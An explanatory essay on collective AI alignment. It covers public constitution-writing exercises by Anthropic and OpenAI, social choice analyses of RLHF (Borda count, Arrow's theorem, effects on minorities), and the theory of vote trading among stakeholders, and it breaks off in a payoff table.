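# Combining stakeholder preferences in AI alignment, and whether vote trading should be allowed

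## How groups of people are asked to decide an AI system's values

A collective alignment process is a procedure in which many people, not only a developer's staff, help decide how an AI system should behave. Its stakeholders are the people whose preferences should count, meaning anyone the system affects, including those who never use it. Stakeholders seldom agree. Some want a chatbot to put the common good first and others want it to put individual liberty first, so no single default will suit both. The process therefore needs preference aggregation, a fixed rule that turns many people's preferences into one collective choice or ranking. When the same people decide several questions together, they can also trade votes, as legislators have long done, by offering a vote on one question in return for someone else's vote on another. How much they can trade depends on what they vote on, which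 differs a good deal among the processes tried so far.

### How a developer sets a model's behaviour

A language model trained only on internet text may produce repetitive or harmful output. Developers correct this in a second stage of training, for which they have mainly used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developer then fits a second model, the reward model, to these choices so that it gives every answer a score. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), where r(A) and r(B) are the answers' scores. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until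 it tends to produce answers with high scores.

RLHF assumes that one true scoring function lies behind everybody's judgements and that disagreement is noise around it. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer and 40 prefer a gentle one. The scores that fit best differ by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41, and training pushes the model towards bluntness. The scores would be the same whether the 40 were careless or wanted something different. RLHF therefore already aggregates preferences, though Conitzer and colleagues consider the way it does so opaque or flawed when the raters are a mixed group. Developers have usually hired these raters through crowdwork platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

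The other method uses a model constitution, a written list of principles that a developer trains an AI model to follow. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the technique in 2022. The model drafts an answer and revises it several times, each time to fit a principle drawn from the list, and the revised answers are used to train it. A separate model then reads a prompt, some of the principles and two candidate answers, and estimates which answer fits the principles better. These estimates replace human raters' choices in training the reward model. People therefore influence the model through the wording of the list rather than through thousands of small comparisons. By their own description, the researchers wrote the first list in a fairly ad hoc way.

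Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude's Constitution* plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the model's behaviour. It runs to 84 pages, and *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, contrasts its long explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways with the concise list that came before. OpenAI's Model Spec, which dates from 2024, ranks the instructions a model may receive, so that the company's hard rules override a developer's or a user's wishes. Microsoft published a code of conduct for its models in September 2026. None of these texts guarantees how a model will behave. At a Harvard panel that month, Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's internal think tank conceded that Claude does not always follow its constitution, according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

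### What developers have asked the public

The best-documented attempt to have the public write a constitution for an AI system took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, invited Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where each person marks short statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes, participants could add statements for others to vote on.

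Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation and the removal of duplicates left 275 statements. Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person (their totals imply 38), so a typical participant judged about one in seven or eight of the remaining statements. Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers ranked the statements by the product of the two groups' rates of agreement. They worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, so that the two would be comparable. They also merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction to "choose the response that" best fits it.

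*Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's 2023 account of the project, lists among the rejected statements one that told the AI to put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another that told it to put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither had the support of both groups, so the public constitution omits them. The principles it does include could still conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they added each one independently and left the trade-offs to the model.

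The team trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two texts overlapped, but the public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge (72.3 against 72.4 per cent), while the public model gave fewer stereotyped answers on all nine social dimensions of a bias test. Anthropic's post reports no significant difference in harmlessness, while the later paper reports a barely significant one. None of the tests measured whether either model followed its constitution, so they cannot show that the participants got what they had voted for.

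In the same year, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design and test ways for the public to set rules for AI systems. The teams produced prototypes and pilot studies, but OpenAI did not have to adopt any of the resulting rules. One project, InclusiveAI, tested voting methods that let participants express how strongly they care about an issue. By February 2025, OpenAI was running its own pilots, in which each participant reviewed proposed rules and model behaviour.

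OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a larger exercise with about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, all able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ, and explained the rankings. Participants did not vote on the Model Spec or read it in full. OpenAI also built a model that ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

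Turning those gaps into rules took much interpretation. In one version of the procedure, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they improved the match with the crowd. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes by hand. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside. Participants did not get to see the final proposals and say whether they reflected what they had meant.

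*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a January 2026 follow-up, used the same data to study people's reasons. Participants had also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, with the sign showing direction and the size showing how much they cared. These ratings record intensity, which an agree-or-disagree vote leaves out. The full dataset keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including criteria that conflict. On a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and it drops both of those requests. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views in the pool. When 982 people ranked new answers, the higher-scoring answer won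 a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, so the scores help predict what people want, but individuals still often disagree with them.

### How much the public has actually decided

In all these exercises, the developer made the final decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) presents a scale, the Democracy Levels, which runs from L0 to L5 and measures how much decision-making power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

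| Level | What happens to rules on persuasion |
|---|---|
| L0, unilateral | The company writes the rules alone. |
| L1, informing | The public makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it sees fit. |
| L2, specifying | The public writes usable rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance. |
| L3, binding | The public's rules take effect without a veto, provided they are feasible. |
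| L4, initiating | A condition fixed in advance starts a binding process automatically. |
| L5, metagovernance | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes run. |

Ovadya and colleagues rate the 2023 constitution exercise as "arguably" L1. Its main product was a research model, although they report that one clause was later used in training a deployed model. They say the exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the public's statements and accept or reject them. OpenAI's 2025 exercise also fits the definition of L1. The scale does not measure the quality of the process, which Ovadya and colleagues assess separately, asking among other things whether participants are representative and informed and whether the process can withstand strategic behaviour. They warn that a company that moves up the levels with a poor process may bind itself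 to a poor decision.

The level also matters for vote trading, because a participant who gives up a vote on one principle to win another needs some assurance that winning will have some effect. At L1, the developer can discard the result on either principle.

Little has changed since. More than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official, commented on Claude's 2026 constitution. One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic has been open that the constitution does not flow from the governed, according to the Harvard Gazette. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the text does not specify who must approve changes to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee may propose a change to the Model Spec, that a broad set of internal stakeholders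 approves the final version, and that the company is investing in collective alignment. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a survey that asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI but did not have them vote on any principles. The most common fear was job loss, at 64 per cent.

Outsiders have proposed a larger role for citizens. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of randomly chosen citizens that would select model constitutions. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, on how fast the technology should advance. For now, a small number of decision-makers typically makes the consequential choices in AI development, as Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*.

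### Four points at which preferences are combined

Most public input so far has concerned single answers. In RLHF and in OpenAI's 2025 exercise, a person ranks the answers to one prompt, then goes on to the next. A ranking may involve several issues at once, such as tone, honesty and political balance, but raters don't vote on any of them separately. It is hard to see what two raters would trade. One could promise to favour cautious answers if the other favoured neutral ones, but they may see different prompts, and neither would know how much the promise was worth.

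On Polis, the same pool of people votes on many statements, each about a single principle, and each statement is accepted or rejected on its own votes. This is the textbook setting for vote trading. A participant who cares a lot about accessibility and very little about how the model discusses politics could trade votes with someone who has the opposite priorities. The 2023 exercise came close to this setting, except that each person voted on only a fraction of the statements.

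A group might instead adopt or reject a whole constitution. Every voter again faces all the issues, but in a package vote, a single yes or no on several measures together, so nobody has a separate vote on accessibility to trade away. Any bargaining happens earlier, among the people who draft the text and decide which clauses will attract enough supporters. Frazier's council would come in after the drafting, since its members would choose among finished constitutions rather than write their own.

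The fourth possibility is to choose representatives and let them decide. Conitzer and colleagues discuss drawing a representative sample (as citizens' assemblies do), electing an assembly in proportion to each group's support, and letting people delegate their say to someone they trust, who may delegate it again. An ordinary stakeholder then makes at most one choice, which is whom to vote for or delegate to. But the representatives may meet repeatedly, learn one another's priorities and vote on one issue after another. This arrangement is the most like a legislature of the four, so the long experience of vote trading in legislatures applies to it most directly.

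### Why ask stakeholders, and the case against

The usual argument for asking stakeholders starts from the fact that somebody has to choose an AI system's values. Anthropic, which wrote its model's constitution itself, conceded in 2023 that developers play an "outsized role" in selecting those values. Conitzer and colleagues expect broader input to make systems fairer and more widely accepted, and to make feedback more accurate on questions of fact, since a varied group is less likely to miss something important. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case is strongest when a decision substantially affects third parties who cannot reasonably opt out, as many decisions about widely used AI systems do. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone cannot settle which ethical trade-offs a model should make, and the same applies to human experts.

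The main objection is that participants do not know enough about the consequences of what they ask for. OpenAI found this in its own exercise, where people judged answers one at a time without weighing one principle against another. For example, they could say whether they wanted a model to write erotica without having to think about children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. The study also did not ask them to consider what happens when millions of people use a permissive rule, for instance to produce targeted political persuasion. OpenAI concluded that it needed more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes. The public may partly agree. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or industry to set guardrails for AI.

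This is a fair criticism of a survey that takes people through twenty prompts. It applies less to an assembly whose members have months to learn and argue, which is why Frazier would give his council three months of briefing before it chose anything. A company that refuses the public's proposals on grounds of expertise also has an interest in the outcome, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it refused for safety or commercial reasons. Expert advice about consequences seems indispensable, but that does not mean experts, least of all the company's own, should decide which consequences are worth accepting.

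Still, the objection points to a gap in the exercises. Participants could say what they wanted on each item, and in OpenAI's case how strongly, but they never had to give up one thing to get another. Vote trading would require them to do so, but it would also let two participants make a deal at the expense of a third who had no part in it. This raises the question of whether participants in a collective alignment process should be allowed to trade votes when they disagree and several issues are open at once.

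## How conflicting preferences are combined, and what happens to minorities

A vote is worth trading only if it can change the result, and that depends on the rule that combines the votes. The choice of rule can also decide the result before anyone trades. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three alternatives, which could be three answers to one prompt or three draft principles.

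| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

### Three rules, three winners

The Borda count, a rule from the 18th century, gives an alternative two points for each voter who ranks it first, one point for each who ranks it second, and none for each who ranks it last. A has 8 first places and 4 second places, for 20 points. B has 9 first places and 6 second places, for 24 points. C has 6 first places and 13 second places, for 25 points. The collective ranking is C, B, A.

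Instant runoff first eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, which is C, with 6 against 8 for A and 9 for B. Four of C's six supporters rank A second and two rank B second, so A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The final ranking is A, B, C, the reverse of the Borda ranking.

Ranked pairs compares the alternatives two at a time. Here 15 of the 23 voters prefer C to A, 13 prefer B to C, and 12 prefer A to B. These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking can match all three. The rule accepts them from largest margin to smallest and skips any that contradicts those already accepted. It accepts C over A (a margin of 7) and B over C (a margin of 3), then skips A over B (a margin of 1). The final ranking is B, C, A.

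Each alternative wins under one of the rules, although the voters' preferences stay the same. This example was chosen to produce different winners, and the rules pick the same winner much more often when one alternative has broad support. But the 2023 public constitution also depended on the choice of rule, because it ranked statements by the product of the two opinion groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group had held 80 per cent of the participants. A statement supported by 90 per cent of that group and 30 per cent of the other would have had 78 per cent support overall, but a product of only 0.27. A statement supported by 65 per cent of each group would have had 65 per cent support overall and a product of 0.42. The product rule would have ranked the second statement above the first, reversing the order given by a headcount.

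### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, can meet a few modest-looking requirements for combining people's rankings of three or more alternatives. The rule must produce a complete and consistent collective ranking whatever rankings people submit. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B. The collective order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, not on where they put C.

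Formally, let X be a set of at least three alternatives, and let F assign a collective ranking R to every possible list of individual rankings (R₁, …, Rₙ). Write x Pᵢ y when voter i strictly prefers x to y, and x P y when the collective ranking places x strictly above y. Suppose F satisfies two conditions:

- Unanimity: if x Pᵢ y for every voter i, then x P y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every voter orders x and y the same way in two lists of rankings, then F orders x and y the same way for both lists.

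Then there is a voter d such that, whatever rankings the voters submit and for any options x and y, if d strictly prefers x to y, the combined ranking places x strictly above y.

The Borda count fails the second condition. If the nine voters who rank B, C, A move A up to second place, C falls from 25 points to 16 and B, still on 24, overtakes it, even though no voter has changed their order of B and C.

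Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that a rule without dictators or people with a veto must relax independence, letting a third alternative affect the choice between two. Many rules do this in different ways, and Arrow's theorem does not determine which to use. The theorem also assumes that voters submit only rankings, so it does not directly cover rules that compare how strongly people feel.

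### Standard RLHF as a Borda count

A developer that trains a model on pooled human comparisons has chosen one of these rules, usually without saying so. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, set out the proof that the rule is close to a Borda count. They consider an idealised case with unlimited comparisons, in which the reward model may give each answer any score it likes. Call the share of comparisons an answer wins against a randomly drawn rival its win rate. When the Bradley–Terry scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual one:

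actual win rate of y = average over rivals z of e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(z))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score r(y). If annotators compare every pair equally often, the win rate is also proportional to the Borda score, which gives an answer one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. With three answers, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one.

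If the 23 voters were raters and compared every pair of answers, the fitted scores would be about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A. Training would favour C, even though it has the fewest first places and 13 of the 23 raters prefer B to C.

The Borda count can help or hurt a group that differs from the rest. Halpern and colleagues explain that it rewards answers that do acceptably against many rivals and marks down those that some people love and others hate. Suppose 55 raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 45 rank them Y, Z, X. Y gets 145 points and X gets 110, so the smaller group's first choice wins because the larger group finds it tolerable. A minority's favourite loses if everyone else ranks it last. Critics have long complained that the Borda count favours bland alternatives.

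The next stage of training can do more damage than the scoring. In the idealised version, the trained model gives an answer with a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the score and β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. In the earlier case, 60 raters prefer a blunt answer and 40 prefer a gentle one. If the untrained model was equally likely to give either, then with β at 1 the trained model is blunt 60 per cent of the time, which matches the raters. With β at 10, the odds of a blunt answer become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model is blunt 98 per cent of the time, even though 40 per cent of the raters still prefer a gentle answer.

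The result also depends on features of the method that are unrelated to anyone's preferences. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that the fitted scores are sensitive to them. If the 23-voter example also included a paraphrase of C, and raters split evenly between it and the original, B would gain another 13 wins and rise to 37. C would gain only 11.5 and rise to 36.5, losing its lead to B. The survey describes a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but someone has to define "close".

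Some developers also replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This changes the voting rule, even though it looks like data cleaning. The new rule, named after A. H. Copeland, counts how many rivals each alternative beats by majority. Here each of the three alternatives beats exactly one other, so they tie.

A reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so it cannot set each score independently. As a result, it can misrank two answers even when all annotators agree on which is better. Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen when the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, because the model fits other comparisons better by getting this one wrong. The proof shows that such cases exist but does not suggest they are common.

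### A proposal to choose the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues propose that developers pick the rule deliberately. They call their approach reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, or RLCHF. In its simpler form it adds one step to the usual procedure:

1. Several people rank the same set of answers to a prompt.
2. A voting rule, chosen in advance, merges their rankings into one collective ranking.
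3. The developer trains the reward model on the collective rankings instead of the individual ones.
4. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before.

This requires several people to judge the same answers. OpenAI's 2025 exercise produced roughly this kind of data. A second form needs less overlap because the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would judge an answer. The developer then uses the model to simulate the judgements of a representative group and applies the voting rule to those. But a prediction based on similar people is not a person's own vote, and the predictions will probably be least accurate for small groups about whom there is little data.

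RLCHF does not by itself protect anyone, because a developer could choose a rule that always follows the majority. It does let people see the rule and argue about it. They would also need to check the finished model, since Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with good properties may not produce a language model with the same ones.

The survey also covers methods that don't use a single score. One, the maximal lottery, chooses at random among the answers, with probabilities set so that no other answer or lottery would beat it by majority on average. For the 23 voters, it picks B with probability 7/11, A with probability 3/11 and C with probability 1/11. These probabilities reflect the cycle among the majorities, which a single ranking would hide.

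### What averaging does to a minority

Another way to combine preferences is to describe each person by a preference vector, a list of weights for how much each feature of an outcome matters to them, and then average the vectors. In 2018 Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this for the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The car would score each outcome with the averaged weights and choose the one with the higher score.

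*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how this affects a minority. Its model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. It assumes that the comparisons are spread evenly in every direction, so two vectors separated by an angle of φ degrees disagree on a fraction φ/180 of the comparisons.

Suppose 70 per cent of people care only about the first of two features, giving them the vector (1, 0), and 30 per cent care only about the second, giving them (0, 1). The vectors are 90 degrees apart, so the groups disagree on half of all comparisons. The average vector, (0.7, 0.3), is about 23 degrees from the majority's vector and 67 degrees from the minority's. The minority therefore gets its way in about 23/90, or 26 per cent, of disputed comparisons, which is less than its 30 per cent share of the population even though everyone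 has told the truth.

The minority falls further short of its share as the disagreement grows. If the two vectors are 60 degrees apart, the same minority wins about 28 per cent of disputes. At 150 degrees, it wins about 13 per cent.

The minority can do even worse if the groups misreport their preferences. The majority can always submit a vector that cancels the minority's influence. In the example, it would report roughly (0.90, −0.43), as if it disliked the feature the minority cares about. The average then points along (1, 0), and the minority wins no disputes. The minority can exaggerate too, but against an honest majority its best misreport moves the average only from 23 to 25 degrees, which raises its share of disputes won from 26 to 28 per cent. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two reports form a stable pair, meaning that neither group can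 gain by changing its own. Sometimes no stable pair exists.

The model is simpler than reality, where groups are not uniform and a majority of millions would struggle to agree on a false report. The result for truthful voters requires no coordination, though, so it seems the more relevant of the two for existing systems. It arises because the car always takes the option with the higher average score. If the car instead picked a person at random for each decision and followed that person's preference, the minority would win 30 per cent of disputes. Economists call this method a random dictatorship. It is strategyproof, meaning that no single participant can gain by misreporting preferences, but its drawback is that a person with very unusual preferences will occasionally decide the outcome.

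### Whose feedback moves the model

Pooled RLHF may resemble a random dictatorship, which answers each question by picking a labeller at random and following that labeller's choice. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) prove that the two have the same average effect on each person's welfare, assuming that people's preferences are weighted sums of fixed features and that the model is asked the same mix of questions in use as in training.

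This sounds better for minorities than the results above because their model keeps giving varied answers, in the proportions that the fitted scores predict. It matches the case where β was 1 and 40 per cent of the answers stayed gentle. A developer that pushes the model harder towards the top score loses this proportionality.

A guarantee about the average does not protect everyone either. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several methods on a dataset of more than 200,000 comparisons of chatbot answers by over 3,000 people in five countries. They kept the 2,387 people who had given at least 20 responses, and estimated each person's preferences on 15 features. They counted a person as harmed if the model left them worse off than a random choice between the two answers would. Pooled RLHF, a random dictatorship and even the method that maximised total welfare each harmed some people.

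The researchers then set a minimum for everyone's welfare. Nobody fell below it, but average welfare dropped, and dropped further as they raised the minimum. Most of the drop came from accommodating a few people whose preferences were hard to satisfy. A developer that adopts such a minimum must decide how much everybody else should give up for these people, and it can't determine that from preference data, however much it collects.

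The same paper works out which pieces of feedback have the most influence. Giving extra weight to one person's answer to one question changes total welfare by the product of two quantities: the gap between how likely the person and the model are to choose that answer, and a measure of how much changes on that question affect total welfare. Extra weight on feedback that matches what the model already does therefore has no effect, while extra weight on a dissenter's feedback can raise or lower welfare substantially. At the RLHF solution, these effects average to zero over the training data, but they need not be zero for any particular person. Different weights could then raise total welfare, but the developer would need to know who gave which answers to find them.

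The choice of method matters more for some subjects than for others. Besides chatbot answers, Wojtowicz and colleagues studied choices about kidney allocation, food donations and the Moral Machine's crashes. On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features counted in favour of an option but differed over how much they counted. Many people wanted opposite things when the subject was chatbot answers or crashes. In all four cases, a random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. In theory it can lose almost all of it, when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite.

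Ordinary comparisons may not reveal such a case. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same 50–50 result as one split evenly between passionate supporters of each. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart. The intensity ratings in OpenAI's follow-up data address this problem more directly.

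The discussion so far takes the pool of labellers as given, but Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that a developer already sets people's weights implicitly when it decides who enters the pool. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that when OpenAI hired labellers for InstructGPT, its early effort to train a model to follow instructions, it applied a "soft" rejection to candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. This was a sensible way to hire, since the researchers were open about aligning the model to their own preferences. The same screening would make little sense for consulting the public, because it would remove people with unusual views before any voting rule was applied.

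### The case that RLHF respects majorities

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend the standard method in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They argue that RLHF works well in practice, even though it can violate many of the conditions that social choice theorists care about, because the violations depend on unusual patterns of preference. Under assumptions that they consider mild and often true of real data, RLHF ranks answers as majorities would and gives the top score to an answer that beats every other by majority. They also propose a small change to the training objective that secures these properties more generally.

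If a single set of scores accounts for how often the population prefers each answer to each other one, then a majority prefers the higher-scoring answer in every pair. The Borda ranking then matches the majority ranking, and cycles like the one among the 23 voters cannot occur.

This is a good reply to the charge that RLHF produces arbitrary results. It is much less reassuring about minorities, since a method can follow the majority on every question and leave the same 30 per cent of people on the losing side each time. Xiao and colleagues themselves introduce group preference matching, a test of whether a model reflects the preferences of different groups, and find that RLHF fails it. Whether that is a defect depends on whether one thinks an AI system owes a minority influence in proportion to its size or only a fair chance to be in the majority.

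### Whether the ratings are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to every rule considered so far. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, they argue that many ratings do not express a stable preference, so it is premature to ask how to combine them. People answer questions even when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

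In two datasets, people sometimes gave different scores to very similar items. In PRISM, which collects ratings of chatbot answers, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20 per cent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs, or 36 per cent. One person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

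The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot. Only one looked like a genuine view that was still forming. These numbers are small, and the sorting required judgement. The cases were also selected for being inconsistent, so they can't be used to estimate how many ratings overall reflect no real preference.

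People who rated harm inconsistently also tended to rate it lower, by about 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Adding more raters would average out random noise, but it would not remove this error, because it leans in one direction.

A defender of RLHF can reply that better statistical models could allow for unreliable raters, and that many comparisons involve a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the second point and leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce better models. Filtering would shift the collective verdict towards caution, and it might exclude people who were torn between two reasonable views. Somebody has to decide whose answers are consistent enough to count, and that decision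 can change the result as much as the choice between Borda and instant runoff.

Unstable preferences would be an even greater problem for vote trading than for a simple count, because a trader has to know which of two issues matters more to them and still think so when the votes are cast.

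## How a vote trade works

Suppose three equal blocs of stakeholders, A, B and C, know what they want and how much they want it. They vote on an AI model's constitution one clause at a time. Each bloc votes together, and a clause passes if at least two blocs support it. Clause 1 tells the model to lead pupils towards an answer instead of supplying it. Bloc A, mostly teachers, values this at +5 on a common scale of benefit. Bloc B finds it a small nuisance and values it at −2. Bloc C, people who want quick answers at work, values it at −x, with x left open for now. Clause 2 tells the model to give a source for every factual claim. It is worth +5 to B, −2 to A and −x to C.

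If everyone votes honestly, each clause fails by two blocs to one. But A can offer to vote for clause 2 if B will vote for clause 1. Both clauses then pass, A and B gain 3 each, and C loses 2x. C's loss is an externality, since C had no part in the trade. The clauses and numbers are invented, and the example extends theory from work on legislatures and committees to AI alignment.

### Votes for votes, packages and money

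A and B have explicitly traded a vote on one issue for a vote on another. The usual name for this in legislatures is logrolling. The word first described neighbours helping one another clear land. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Riker and Brams (1973) note that the political examples in the dictionaries they consulted, from 1812 onwards, are all disapproving.

A drafter could get the same result by putting both clauses into one measure, which A and B would each support without making an agreement. Casella and Macé (2020) call this an implicit trade in their review of the theory, *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*

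People can also buy votes with money. In an example from the review, a proposal is worth 12 to Ann and 10 to Alex but would cost Bob 30, and Ann and Alex outvote him. If Bob paid each of them 13 to vote his way, all three would be better off. But Bob needs only one extra vote, so he has no reason to buy two. If he pays only Ann, Alex loses 10 and gets no compensation. Casella and Macé explain that an ordinary competitive market in votes has no equilibrium price because a vote's value depends on who holds the other votes. Buying votes with money also gives richer participants more influence, whereas people who trade votes for other votes all start with one vote on each issue.

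### What a trade needs

The deal between A and B depends on several issues being undecided, and on A and B each caring about some of them more than others. Their votes must also be able to change the results, and they must be able to find each other and trust each other's promises.

The two partners need opposite priorities. A gives up 2 to gain 5, and so does B. If A cared equally about both clauses, its gain would only cancel its loss. A and B would agree on the same terms whether C's intensity, x, was 2 or 6.

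For a trade to benefit both partners, each must also give a vote that decides an issue. Casella and Macé credit Riker and Brams with this point. In the example, every clause fails by a single bloc, so changing one bloc's vote is enough to pass it, and any two blocs form a winning coalition. Miller (1977), in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, warns that three-member examples can mislead here. In a larger body, two traders may tip a close vote even if they are far from a majority, and whether they succeed depends on how everyone else votes.

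Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, works out what a trade is worth to a voter who does not know other people's preferences. Suppose she values issue 1 at u₁ and issue 2 at u₂, and gives away her vote on issue 2 for a partner's vote on issue 1. Her expected gain is

2|u₁| × p₁ − 2|u₂| × p₂

p₁ is the chance that the partner disagrees with her on issue 1 and holds the deciding vote there. p₂ is the chance that they disagree on issue 2 and her vote decides it. The 2 appears because Jones counts a win as +u and a defeat as −u. If the partner already agrees with her on issue 1, the extra vote changes nothing.

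With 11 voters, each equally likely to take either side, p₁ and p₂ are both about 12 per cent. With 1,001 voters, roughly the number in the 2023 constitution exercise, they fall to about 1.3 per cent, and they are far smaller when opinion leans clearly one way. Two individuals in a group that size would gain little by trading votes, although two organised blocs could gain a great deal.

Partners also have to find each other. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, expect trading wherever a fairly small number of people vote openly on a continuing series of measures. They expect little of it in a referendum, where a voter doesn't know when the next issue will come up and knows few of the other voters. Asking everyone to announce their priorities would help less than it seems because, as Jones points out, voters would have an incentive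 to misstate them to look like better partners. Someone who already supports clause 1 could pretend to oppose it, then ask for something in return for a vote she would have cast anyway.

Even partners who have found each other may cheat. If B votes for clause 1 and A then votes against clause 2, A gets 5 instead of 3 and B gets −2. B has the same incentive to cheat. When the ballot is secret and the partners will never deal again, neither has much reason to keep the bargain.

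Riker and Brams avoid the problem of broken promises by treating a trade as a physical exchange of ballots, which nobody can take back. Repeated dealings can also solve it. In a model by Carrubba and Volden, which Casella and Macé describe, patient legislators keep their word because they would otherwise lose support for their own later bills. But trust seems to have limits. In laboratory votes run by Fischbacher and Schudy, participants approved early issues more often than late ones, so the people whose issues came last got less help. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (Guerrero and Matter, 2016) explains that real deals are hard to observe because legislators on both sides usually want to keep them secret.

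### When every pair trades

So far C has had nobody to trade with. With four more clauses, every pair of blocs can make a deal like the one between A and B.

| Clause | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −2 | −x |
| 2 | −2 | +5 | −x |
| 3 | −x | +5 | −2 |
| 4 | −x | −2 | +5 |
| 5 | +5 | −x | −2 |
| 6 | −2 | −x | +5 |

If every bloc votes honestly, all six clauses fail, each by two blocs to one. B and C can now trade on clauses 3 and 4, and A and C on clauses 5 and 6. The next table shows the totals for A, B and C, in that order, after each successive trade.

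| Trades made | Any x | x = 2 | x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
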